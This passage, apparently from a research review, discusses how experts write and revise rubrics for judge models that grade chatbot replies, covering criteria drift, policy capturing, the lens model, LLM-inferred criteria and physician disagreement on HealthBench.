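Participants could share a criterion and still interpret it differently. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another was happy for it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the hash character and so matched only the second participant's interpretation. The first had worked out what they meant only after marking several outputs.

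The marks can also become out of date. Several participants went back to change earlier marks, and one person twice marked an output as bad merely to be consistent with previous ones. A team that later tests a judge model against such marks may penalise the model for differing from a verdict the person no longer holds.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved the problem. They compare it to the law, where judges keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. A 40-minute session is too short to settle this. The participants were also software practitioners, and most were working on a task the researchers had chosen. A pharmacist who has answered the ibuprofen question hundreds of times should start with firmer standards.

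In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) found that 12 people who scored essays, job applications, product listings or patients awaiting triage also discovered their criteria gradually. One participant asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" But Chopra and colleagues recruited them for their experience with judge models, so the study provides little evidence about specialists working in their own field.

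### What experts, lay users and models wrote

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, did study specialists. They recruited five dietitians with an average of 12 years' experience, five mathematics teachers with an average of eight, and ten lay users. Half of the lay users had received help from a dietitian or nutritionist, and half from a tutor or teaching assistant. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the same task as the participants.

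Each participant worked through three scenarios. The dietitians and their lay counterparts had questions about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. The teachers and their lay counterparts had requests for a hint, feedback on a mistake and an explanation of quadratic equations. Participants spent about 10 minutes per scenario writing criteria from the question alone. They then read three model outputs and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding criteria. These examples, slightly shortened, come from both stages.

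| Task | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a cereal | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the added sugar and its potential impact |
| Advise on weight loss | Leaves out specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
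| Give an algebra hint | Offers another approach, such as finding common denominators early | Starts from the beginning and points out where the student is | Guides the student without solving the whole problem |
| Explain quadratic equations | Includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | Opens with a few sentences of introduction | States the quadratic formula correctly |

The experts' criteria are the easiest for a judge model to apply because they specify the diets, amounts or formulas to look for. The cereal criterion still needs splitting into three criteria, one for each nutrient.

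A specific criterion can still be wrong. For the patient with Crohn's disease, one dietitian wanted the reply to set a fluid goal in ounces equal to half the patient's weight in pounds, or 70 ounces for a 140-pound patient. The dietitians worked separately, so nobody knows whether the other four would have accepted this rule.

After reading the outputs, the experts wrote about as many criteria as before, but on different subjects. None of the dietitians had initially written a criterion about whether the reply was easy to understand, but in the second stage they wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria each. The average number of criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The second figure counts only additions and revisions, so the drop doesn't mean that the dietitians abandoned their earlier criteria. But if they had started with the outputs, they might have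 thought less about what to ask the patient.

Experts also reacted to mistakes. When an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion excluding both. Another wanted replies to call a cereal's sugar content "high" instead of "likely high" if it exceeded 20% of the daily value. Lay users mostly noticed how the reply treated the reader. One wanted a tutoring reply to let the student finish the problem.

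The models tended to turn whatever they found in the outputs into a requirement, and did not add criteria for what was missing or wrong. Their criteria sometimes contradicted the experts. One model required the reply to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted left out. Another required a breakdown of the next steps in an algebra problem, although a teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first. Szymanski and colleagues ran these models in August 2024 with deliberately minimal instructions, so this finding is probably the least likely to apply to current models.

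Szymanski and colleagues use these results to propose a staged workflow. Experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, return later to annotate outputs slowly instead of ranking them quickly. Lay users contribute criteria about clarity and layout during ordinary usability tests. Models draft basic checks that a reply does what the prompt asks, also before seeing outputs, and help people turn vague preferences into checkable statements. The division of labour is sensible, but nobody has tested the workflow. Szymanski and colleagues also did not test whether criteria from any of these sources make a judge model agree better with people.

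Their last suggestion, using models to improve the wording, needs particular care. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), models clarified rubrics without using any human verdicts. Judge models then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase. A model can make a criterion clearer by choosing a meaning the expert did not intend.

### Learning or fitting

Szymanski and colleagues question how much of the drift they observed was genuine. Experts could fit their standards too closely to the few outputs they have read, just as a machine learning model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

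Some of the changes look like learning. The dietitian who excluded the paleo diet presumably disapproved of it already, and reading the output reminded her to say so. Other changes seem to fit the criteria to the particular outputs the experts read. After reading an output that began by calling the cereal a poor choice, one dietitian required replies to say "right away" whether a product was ideal. This may be a good rule, but she might have preferred a different order if she had seen it done well.

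*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger signs of fitting among 15 practitioners at one company. Participants trying to get a judge model to agree with them made their criteria so specific that a criterion suited to summaries of one article did not work for summaries of others. Some also changed their own expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. These changed verdicts could still reflect learning, since one participant said the judge had been "more accurate than me" and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment.

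Practice doesn't guarantee better judgments, either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds of marking chatbot answers, but not necessarily more accurate. In at least one case, they seemed to value length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy.

The mix of good and bad examples can also change people's threshold for telling them apart. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals tried to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. When blast cells became rarer and people learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast, though the effect was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, their reluctance changed little or not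 at all.

Other experiments have found the opposite. Lyu and colleagues describe one in which people judged, without feedback, whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rarer, they began to call more of the ambiguous, purplish dots blue. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar but small effect on what people count as a symptom. A physician who reads mostly excellent replies might therefore start to treat minor faults as serious, but the evidence is too mixed to predict this with confidence.

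The study of dietitians and teachers can't separate learning from fitting because everyone in a given field read the same outputs. It also had no group that revised its criteria in a second session without reading outputs, so some of the additions may have come from having more time. A better experiment would give randomly chosen groups of experts different sets of outputs for the same question. It would suggest learning if the groups' final criteria became more alike, and fitting if each group's criteria followed the peculiarities of its own set.

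The answer affects when a team should stop changing its rubric. If drift is learning, stopping early preserves the experts' oversights, so the team should wait until new outputs no longer prompt useful changes, then mark the earlier outputs again under the final criteria. If drift is fitting, each extra round ties the rubric more closely to one model's typical outputs, and the team should protect the standards that experts set beforehand.

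The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict for the task. Or they may have relaxed it because the model kept breaking it, in which case the rubric would give a better model no credit for getting every entity right. One way to find out is to ask them whether they would accept the same lapse from a competent colleague.

I think a mixture of the two is most likely, and a team can judge each change separately. A new criterion that identifies a danger or an omission is usually worth keeping if the expert also endorses it for replies she has not seen, but a change that excuses a fault needs a better reason than that the fault is common.

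Varied samples help under both readings, though for different reasons. Learning requires examples of many faults, which three outputs will seldom contain. If a fault occurs in 5% of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in three random replies is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The chance rises to 64% with 20 replies, the number one EvalGen participant thought everyone should read first, and to 95% with 59. Deliberately including bad replies requires less reading, and using several models and several versions of the question makes it harder to fit the criteria to any one model or version.

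Freezing the wording does not freeze the people who apply it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which people rated research ideas in two waves, with some control ideas included in both. The researchers corrected each person's later ratings as follows:

corrected rating = later rating − (later control rating − earlier control rating)

If a pharmacist gives the same control reply 7 out of 10 in March and 5 in June, the correction adds 2 points to each of her June ratings. This assumes that her standards have shifted by the same amount for every reply. It also treats the shift as an error, which makes sense when comparing two versions of a model but would erase a real improvement in her judgement.

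### A rubric for a teaching chatbot

A three-person team at a private American university faced these difficulties under a deadline while building a chatbot to advise university teachers. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed the team for 12 weeks in 2025 for *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. One of the researchers joined the team and observed its work for about 71 hours.

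The developers first drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared chatbot replies with a judge model's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. When they disagreed with the scores, they clarified wording, adjusted scales and added context. But they could not rerun the judge during the session to test their edits, so they made only minor changes.

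One expert asked for this kind of live feedback. It would help, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that an edit was bad. The judge may be insensitive to the change, and the expert could then waste time rewriting a good criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria and left the replies unchanged. The verdict changed as it should have in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma as the judge and 32.2% with LLaMA.

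The experts also struggled to remember that they were evaluating the criteria, not the chatbot. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. Another wanted the criteria in advance, to have time to connect them with their own work.

When the team later asked experts to rate whole conversations, the work proved so tedious that the developers took over, believing the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They also looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model, and suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most scores on it were perfect. This is reasonable when choosing between two models, but it is dangerous to edit a rubric this way. If both chatbots always kept a teacher's confidences, the team might drop the confidentiality criterion and fail to notice when a later version broke it.

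The experts took part out of curiosity about AI, for the pay, and because they trusted the university. Some said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. One, a self-described sceptic, thought the project needed a range of opinions. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 practice conversations with a simulated teacher, though one reported managing only two or three at a time before the problems became repetitive.

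They also worried about who would control their knowledge. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," said one, who joked about the system taking their job. The developers modeled 1,000 synthetic conversations on the practice ones, which made the original contributions harder to trace. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts at the outset whether their material will be used for training, evaluation or a released product, and agreeing with them on limits to its reuse. This is fair to the experts and probably produces better rubrics, since people who fear being replaced have a reason to withhold their most useful knowledge.

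### A practical sequence

A team can get most of the benefit of reading outputs, with less risk of fitting the criteria to them, if it starts with the question alone. Before seeing any outputs, the pharmacist writes her criteria for the warfarin patient, or an interviewer draws them out of her. The team saves a dated copy so that it can see any later changes.

Next she reads perhaps 20 to 30 varied replies without seeing a judge model's scores. Some should come from different models, and some should contain planted faults, such as a false reassurance or a warning buried at the end. She comments on particular sentences before giving an overall verdict. Patients can read the same replies and mark what they don't understand.

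The team then revises the rubric. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a cautious procedure in which a model compares experts' comments with the existing rubric, keeps or strengthens each criterion, and adds new ones only for points the rubric doesn't cover. The pharmacist should approve every change and give a reason for it that does not mention the particular reply. She should also look for criteria to remove. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), rubrics refined from experts' comments covered more of the reference criteria in five of six fields, but on average they also contained slightly more excessive or inappropriate content.

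Finally, she marks a random sample of replies that played no part in the revision, and re-marks a few earlier ones to check whether her standards have changed. Chopra and colleagues' scoring tool helps at this stage by storing the user's verdicts and showing how closely the automatic scores match them after each revision. If the new replies reveal an important fault that the rubric misses, the team revises the rubric again and draws another sample. Otherwise, it freezes the rubric for that round of evaluation and reopens it when the model or its users change, or when training exposes a new fault. Even if 30 random replies contain no fault missing from the rubric, such faults could still occur in up to nearly one reply in ten, at the 95% confidence level.

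## Inferring criteria from the judgements experts make

Interviews and annotation sessions both depend on experts putting their standards into words. A team can instead collect an expert's verdicts and work out which features of the outputs predict them. This can reveal patterns the expert has never noticed, such as a pharmacist's tendency to give higher marks to replies that open with a warning about bleeding.

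The idea of inferring criteria from experts' judgements is about a century old. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, mentions a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who proposed using statistics to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists call the method judgement analysis or policy capturing.

### Policy capturing

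The analyst first lists the cues, meaning the features that might influence the expert, and codes every case on each of them. The expert then rates the cases. Linear regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to her ratings:

predicted rating = constant + (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + …

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) treats the weights fitted to an expert's judgements as the expert's "policy". The analyst can then compare these weights with the ones the expert reports.

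The method needs many ratings. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues compared family doctors' tacit and stated policies for prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs. They used 13 cues and 130 imaginary patients, or ten patients per cue. Dawes recommends 15 to 20 cases per cue, because with fewer, the fitted weights may predict new cases worse than equal weights would. At that rate, each expert would have to rate 165 to 220 replies for a rubric with 11 criteria, the median in HealthBench.

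The wording of the question also affects which criteria are inferred. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors judging patients with chronic back pain gave more weight to mobility and current pain when they rated how severe a case was, and more weight to motivation when they rated the risk of future disability. Similarly, asking a pharmacist which reply is better may produce different criteria from asking which is safer.

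Suppose a pharmacist rates eight replies to the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen. She divides 100 points among her criteria by importance, giving 60 to accuracy, 30 to putting the warning first and 10 to length. These are her ratings out of ten, invented for this example.

| Reply | Free of errors | Long | Warning first | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 3 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 2 |
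| 3 | no | yes | no | 4 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 7 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | 3 |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | 6 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | 7 |

The replies contain every combination of the three features once, so each feature's weight is the average rating of the four replies with it minus the average of the four without it. Long replies average 6 and short ones 3, which gives length a weight of 3. Accuracy and the position of the warning each have a weight of 1 (an average of 5 with the feature and 4 without). Scaled to total 100, the weights are 60 for length and 20 for each of the others. The three features account for 85% of the variation in her ratings.

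Eight replies are far too few for an analysis, but even with 800 it would be rash to conclude that she cares more about length than accuracy. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a mismatch may come from a fault in either the fitting or the questioning. The errors in these replies may have been trivial, such as a misspelt brand name, and a dangerous error might have lowered a reply's score by far more than one point. The long replies may also have contained useful advice that the analyst did not code. Or dividing 100 points may be an unnatural way for her to describe what she values.

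### The lens model equation

The lens model compares a judge's ratings with what turns out to be true. In Goldberg's study, a classic example, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores per patient to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg could check the ratings against the patients' actual diagnoses.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the equation in this form:

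r<sub>a</sub> = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

| Term | Meaning | Goldberg's average |
|---|---|---|
| r<sub>a</sub> | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true outcomes | 0.28 |
| R<sub>e</sub> | Predictability of the outcome: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts it | 0.46 |
| R<sub>s</sub> | Consistency: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
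| G | Knowledge: the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums | 0.68 |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge: the correlation between what the two sums fail to predict in the outcomes and in the ratings | 0.08 |

With Goldberg's figures, the first half of the equation comes to 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second half adds about 0.05. The total matches the psychologists' accuracy of 0.28, apart from rounding.

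Four of the five terms require a true outcome. A team judging chatbot replies seldom has one, because many of the patients are invented and nobody knows what happened to the real ones. Without one, the team can estimate only R<sub>s</sub> and the expert's weights, which show how predictable the pharmacist is but not whether she is right. Among Goldberg's psychologists, consistency was unrelated to accuracy.

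### When a model of the judge beats the judge

A psychologist may rate the same case differently on different occasions, whereas a weighted sum always gives the same answer. Goldberg therefore replaced each psychologist with the weighted sum fitted to that psychologist's own ratings. Researchers call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name. Setting R<sub>s</sub> to 1 removes the second half of the equation and leaves G × R<sub>e</sub>, or 0.31, slightly above the psychologists' 0.28.

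In 86% of cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist whose judgements it modelled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists. He did not use the correct diagnoses to fit them. The formulas improved on the psychologists by applying the same policy consistently, without the errors caused by fatigue or distraction.

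Dawes found that the experts' own weights contributed little to predictive accuracy. He and a colleague replaced them with random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue, and also tried equal weights. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the predictions and the true outcome.

| Prediction | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
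| Students' grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining what they see into an overall judgement. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did. This is a good argument for having experts score each criterion separately and using a formula to combine the scores.

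It would be wrong to infer that the points in a rubric never matter. Dawes was measuring how well formulas rank cases, while a pass mark depends on the actual score. His result also holds only if the cues do not pull against each other. Take two scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, where X and Y are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ. The correlation between the two scores is:

(4 + 5ρ) ÷ (5 + 4ρ)

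If one score gives X twice the weight of Y and another swaps those weights, the two scores have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, so the swap changes the ranking only moderately. If X is completeness and Y is brevity, and the correlation between them is −0.5, the correlation between the two scores drops to 0.50. A team whose criteria conflict in this way has to choose the weights carefully.

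Bootstrapping also helps experts, who usually write the rubrics, less than it helps novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges themselves by 0.07 on average, but by 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall gain to 0.23 in a subset of the studies. Four tasks had a subjective standard, such as another physician's opinion, and are the closest to judging AI outputs. The average gain on these tasks was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so the models may have been no better than the judges.

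In Goldberg's study, the low value of C means that the formulas lost little insight by leaving out the part of the psychologists' judgements that they could not predict. But the psychologists saw only the 11 numbers that the formulas used. A pharmacist reads the whole reply, while a formula gets only the features someone has coded, so the part of her rating that the formula cannot predict may include the tacit knowledge the team wants. It would make sense to interview her about the replies where her rating differs most from the formula's prediction.

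A weighted sum can also fit an expert's ratings well when her rule has a different form. In an experiment Dawes describes, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The true formula multiplied these features together, yet weighted sums fitted to people's estimates correlated more closely with the true values (0.89) than the estimates themselves did (0.84). A pharmacist who fails every reply that calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin is using that criterion as a gate, meaning that the error fails the reply whatever else it contains. If such replies are rare, a weighted sum may predict her ratings well even though it allows other merits to make up for the error. The team can look for gates by improving a dangerous reply in every other respect and checking whether her rating rises.

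### Asking a language model to find the pattern

Policy capturing can only find cues that someone thought to code, whereas a language model can read the cases and propose the cues. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. They used real online conversations that ended with a mistake by a pupil in first to fifth grade. Each conversation came with two responses to the mistake, one from a novice tutor and one written by an expert teacher.

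The researchers who collected these conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis. The resulting guide has tutors infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it, with a menu of options for each step. Cho and colleagues used this guide to represent what experts can state. For comparison, they gave 320 conversations with both responses to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

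They then tested each guide in two ways. GPT-4o used it to write responses to 122 new mistakes, and 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote five responses each after reading one guide or none. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own responses for how human they sounded.

| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over no guide | Novices' gap behind experts |
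|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Stated by experts in interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Inferred from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Inferred from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guide inferred from conversations was significantly better than the interview guide in both experiments. GPT-4o did worse when it had to rely on its general knowledge instead of the experts' responses. Results were unstable with one to three conversations, and adding more made little difference beyond a certain number.

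The title still overstates the results. The clearest advantage was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The first step in the inferred guide is to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of the responses novices wrote with it opened with a phrase such as "Good try". In the interview guide, encouraging the student is one of 11 possible strategies. The four experts may have been unable to explain how much encouragement matters, but the researchers' choice of a classification scheme could also have hidden its importance. The experts might have put encouragement near the top if asked for a checklist.

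Some of this knowledge was hardly tacit. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a public web page of a college's general tips on correcting students, its responses scored about as well overall as those written with the inferred guide. But responses written with the inferred guide scored 0.40 points higher on usefulness, so the conversations apparently contributed something specific to mathematics.

The scoring is also a problem, because GPT-4o rated its own responses, written with the inferred guide, 0.68 points above those of the expert teachers. Its responses may have been better, but a scale that rates them above the experts' own does not measure how well a guide captures the experts' standards. When eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of responses, their rankings agreed closely with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less so for usefulness (0.54). The inferred guide also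 beat the interview guide when Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with newer Claude models, but not with the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku.

Nobody has yet used either guide as a rubric. A judge model could easily check whether a response "acknowledges the student's effort", but it would have to rely mostly on its own judgement to decide whether the response "clarifies the concept". A direct test would be to turn both guides into criteria and compare how closely a judge model's verdicts match those of expert teachers with each set.

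### Criteria from preferred and rejected answers

Many judgements are a choice between two answers, and contrast-driven methods try to explain each choice. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a language model first examines each answer separately. It selects relevant dimensions, such as factual accuracy or completeness, and supports each finding with a passage from the answer and the part of the instruction it concerns. The model then compares the two profiles and writes a short rubric that explains the difference. A judge model uses this rubric to choose between the answers, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the judge picks the rejected answer. They used 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model to write rubrics in the same way.

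In one case, the instruction asked for an executive summary of a company's website. The rejected answer was long and neatly formatted but broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, a judge model preferred it for its detail. With the contrast-driven rubric, which required that the summary not be cut off mid-sentence, the judge chose the short, complete answer. An expert might never mention this criterion in an interview because human colleagues rarely stop halfway through a sentence.

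Averaged over three benchmarks, a small judge model agreed with the recorded preferences 76.4% of the time without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained on examples without the separate profiles, and 85.8% with the full method. Profiling the answers first seems to account for most of the gain.

However, the rubric writer reads both answers first, so it can tailor the criteria to that pair. The rubric for the executive summary also forbade headings and bullet points that the user had not requested. People may have rejected the long answer only because it was incomplete. The filter can't detect this because any criterion that favours the winner passes, including "uses fewer than 60 words". The pairs came from public datasets, not from a panel of specialists. A team using the method with pharmacists should write the criteria from some of their choices, then test them, without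 rewording, on choices about other questions.

### Bias, rival explanations and pooled experts

Any method that learns to predict an expert's verdicts will learn her biases along with her expertise. If the pharmacist favours long replies because they look thorough, length will help predict her verdicts just as a medical reason would. Bootstrapping removes her inconsistency but preserves a consistent bias, and collecting ratings from more pharmacists doesn't help if they share it. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser.

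Different criteria can also fit the same verdicts. Suppose every long reply includes advice for a patient who has already taken ibuprofen, and no short reply does. A criterion based on length and one based on that advice will then predict the same verdicts, however many such replies the pharmacist rates. To tell the criteria apart, the team has to write short replies that include the advice and long ones that omit it. Language models make such edits easy, but someone must first suspect that the two features go together.

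Pooling ratings can also hide the criteria experts use. If one pharmacist adds three points for a long reply and another subtracts three, a regression on their combined ratings will give length a weight of zero, even though both care about length. Fitting a separate policy to each expert avoids this mistake and shows where they disagree. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this. A guide or rubric inferred from many people's answers may therefore describe a combination of habits that no single expert has.

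### Letting experts accept or reject the criteria

The natural response to these objections is to show the expert each inferred criterion and let her accept or reject it. The pharmacist would presumably refuse to penalize a reply merely for being short, but she might welcome the criterion about ibuprofen already taken.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. This gives some reason for caution about inferred criteria, because the result is encouraging only if the doctors recognised both kinds of policy well.

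In a second experiment, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding on a prescription. The information they chose resembled their own ratings of what influenced them, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. Doctors may therefore know which information they pay attention to, but not which information changes their decisions. A pharmacist could likewise approve a criterion because she always checks for it, even if it has never affected her verdict.

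An expert's approval of an inferred criterion shows that she endorses it, which can be reason enough to keep it. To check that she isn't approving everything that sounds sensible, the team can mix in decoys, such as criteria inferred from the judgements of a colleague with different views. The team can also give her pairs of replies that differ in a single feature, without telling her which feature, and see whether her choices match the criteria she approved.

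When an expert rejects a criterion, the team should expect a judge model to agree less with her old ratings. In the invented example, removing length reduces the share of variation that the features explain from 85% to 15%. A judge model using the remaining criteria would agree much less with the pharmacist's old ratings, even though the rubric now follows her considered view more closely. Before testing the new rubric, the team should ask her to rate new replies that are all of similar length, so that the length bias she rejected cannot affect the comparison.

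## Why experts disagree about the same output

Two pharmacists can read the same reply, apply the same criterion and reach opposite verdicts. Fitting a policy to each one's ratings may show where they differ, but not why, and what to do about the disagreement depends on the reason. Asking more pharmacists helps if the first two were careless, but achieves little if they disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to say.

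### Four sources of disagreement

Most disputes come from missing information about the case, unclear wording in the criterion, random inconsistency in the raters, or different professional standards and values. The table gives an invented example of each, using the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient gives no age, so one pharmacist pictures a healthy 40-year-old and the other a frail 85-year-old | Add the fact, or write a criterion for what a reply should do without it |
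| Unclear wording | "States the bleeding risk" may or may not cover "ibuprofen can interfere with warfarin" | Reword or split the criterion, and add borderline examples |
| Random inconsistency | A tired pharmacist overlooks a warning in the last paragraph | Let raters correct slips, and average more ratings |
| Different standards | One pharmacist wants the chatbot to suggest paracetamol, while the other would leave that to someone who knows the patient's history | Settle the question by an explicit rule, or report each view separately |

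Real patients leave things out, so a benchmark that filled in the missing facts would not test how a chatbot handles gaps. With a criterion such as "asks about age or covers older patients separately", the case can stay incomplete and raters still know how to judge the response.

Researchers who study data labelling have drawn up similar lists. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists four sources of disagreement about toxic online comments: differences between raters, problems in the comment, unclear instructions and true randomness. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers. They separate error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, and argue that problems that look alike in the data often need different remedies.

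Experts sometimes disagree because of simple mistakes, which are worth ruling out first. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their disagreements, corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as equally valid. After this, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment.

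Some evidence also suggests that matching the remedy to the source works. Chen (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, first measured whether people's uncertainty about an item came from ambiguity or disagreement, then added context or discussion accordingly. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, ambiguity fell by 21% to 26% and disagreement by 11% to 22%, depending on the task. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other. The tasks were rating toxic comments and the similarity of word pairs, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to pharmacists.

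### Disputes among HealthBench's physicians

In the largest study of expert disagreement about AI outputs, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The physicians' disagreement rate was 22.5% across 29,511 items, each pairing one reply with one criterion. A statistical model divided the variance in the verdicts into three parts.

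| Part | Share of variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient overall |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The last figure includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad replies on which both physicians agreed, because the model has no term for the individual item. A rough calculation can separate the two. With yes-or-no verdicts, disagreement adds half its rate to the variance, which here is 0.225 ÷ 2, or about 0.11. That is about 62% of the total variance of 0.18, and it includes the 2.4% due to lenient and strict physicians. So of the 81.8 percentage points, roughly 60 are unexplained disagreement and about 20 are real differences between replies.

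The 2.4% also understates how far physicians' standards differ. A physician who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about tone may look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, these differences accounted for about half of the criterion's share, or about 8% of the total.

Their most useful result is about missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the questions by type of uncertainty. More information could resolve the uncertainty in questions that lacked context or were ambiguous, but not in those that involved only genuine medical uncertainty.

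| Type of question | Items | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguity | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute are the disputed share divided by the undisputed share. They were 0.39 (0.28 ÷ 0.72) for questions with missing context or ambiguity and 0.15 for questions with no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55 before rounding. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

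Doctors often argue about unsettled questions, but two doctors who favour different treatments can still agree that a good reply should admit the evidence is weak. If they don't know whether the patient is pregnant, they may make different assumptions and so judge the same reply differently.

The comparison does not prove that filling the gaps would remove the disputes, because questions with missing context may also have been judged against harder criteria. Physicians disagreed most (30%) on the group of criteria about whether a reply seeks more context, and the published comparison does not appear to adjust for the criterion. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A direct test would add the missing facts to half of the questions, chosen at random, and have physicians mark new replies to both halves.

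Little else predicted disputes. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disputes than factual ones, but the study used only 34 criteria, most of them broad, so it was a weak test of whether wording affects disagreement.

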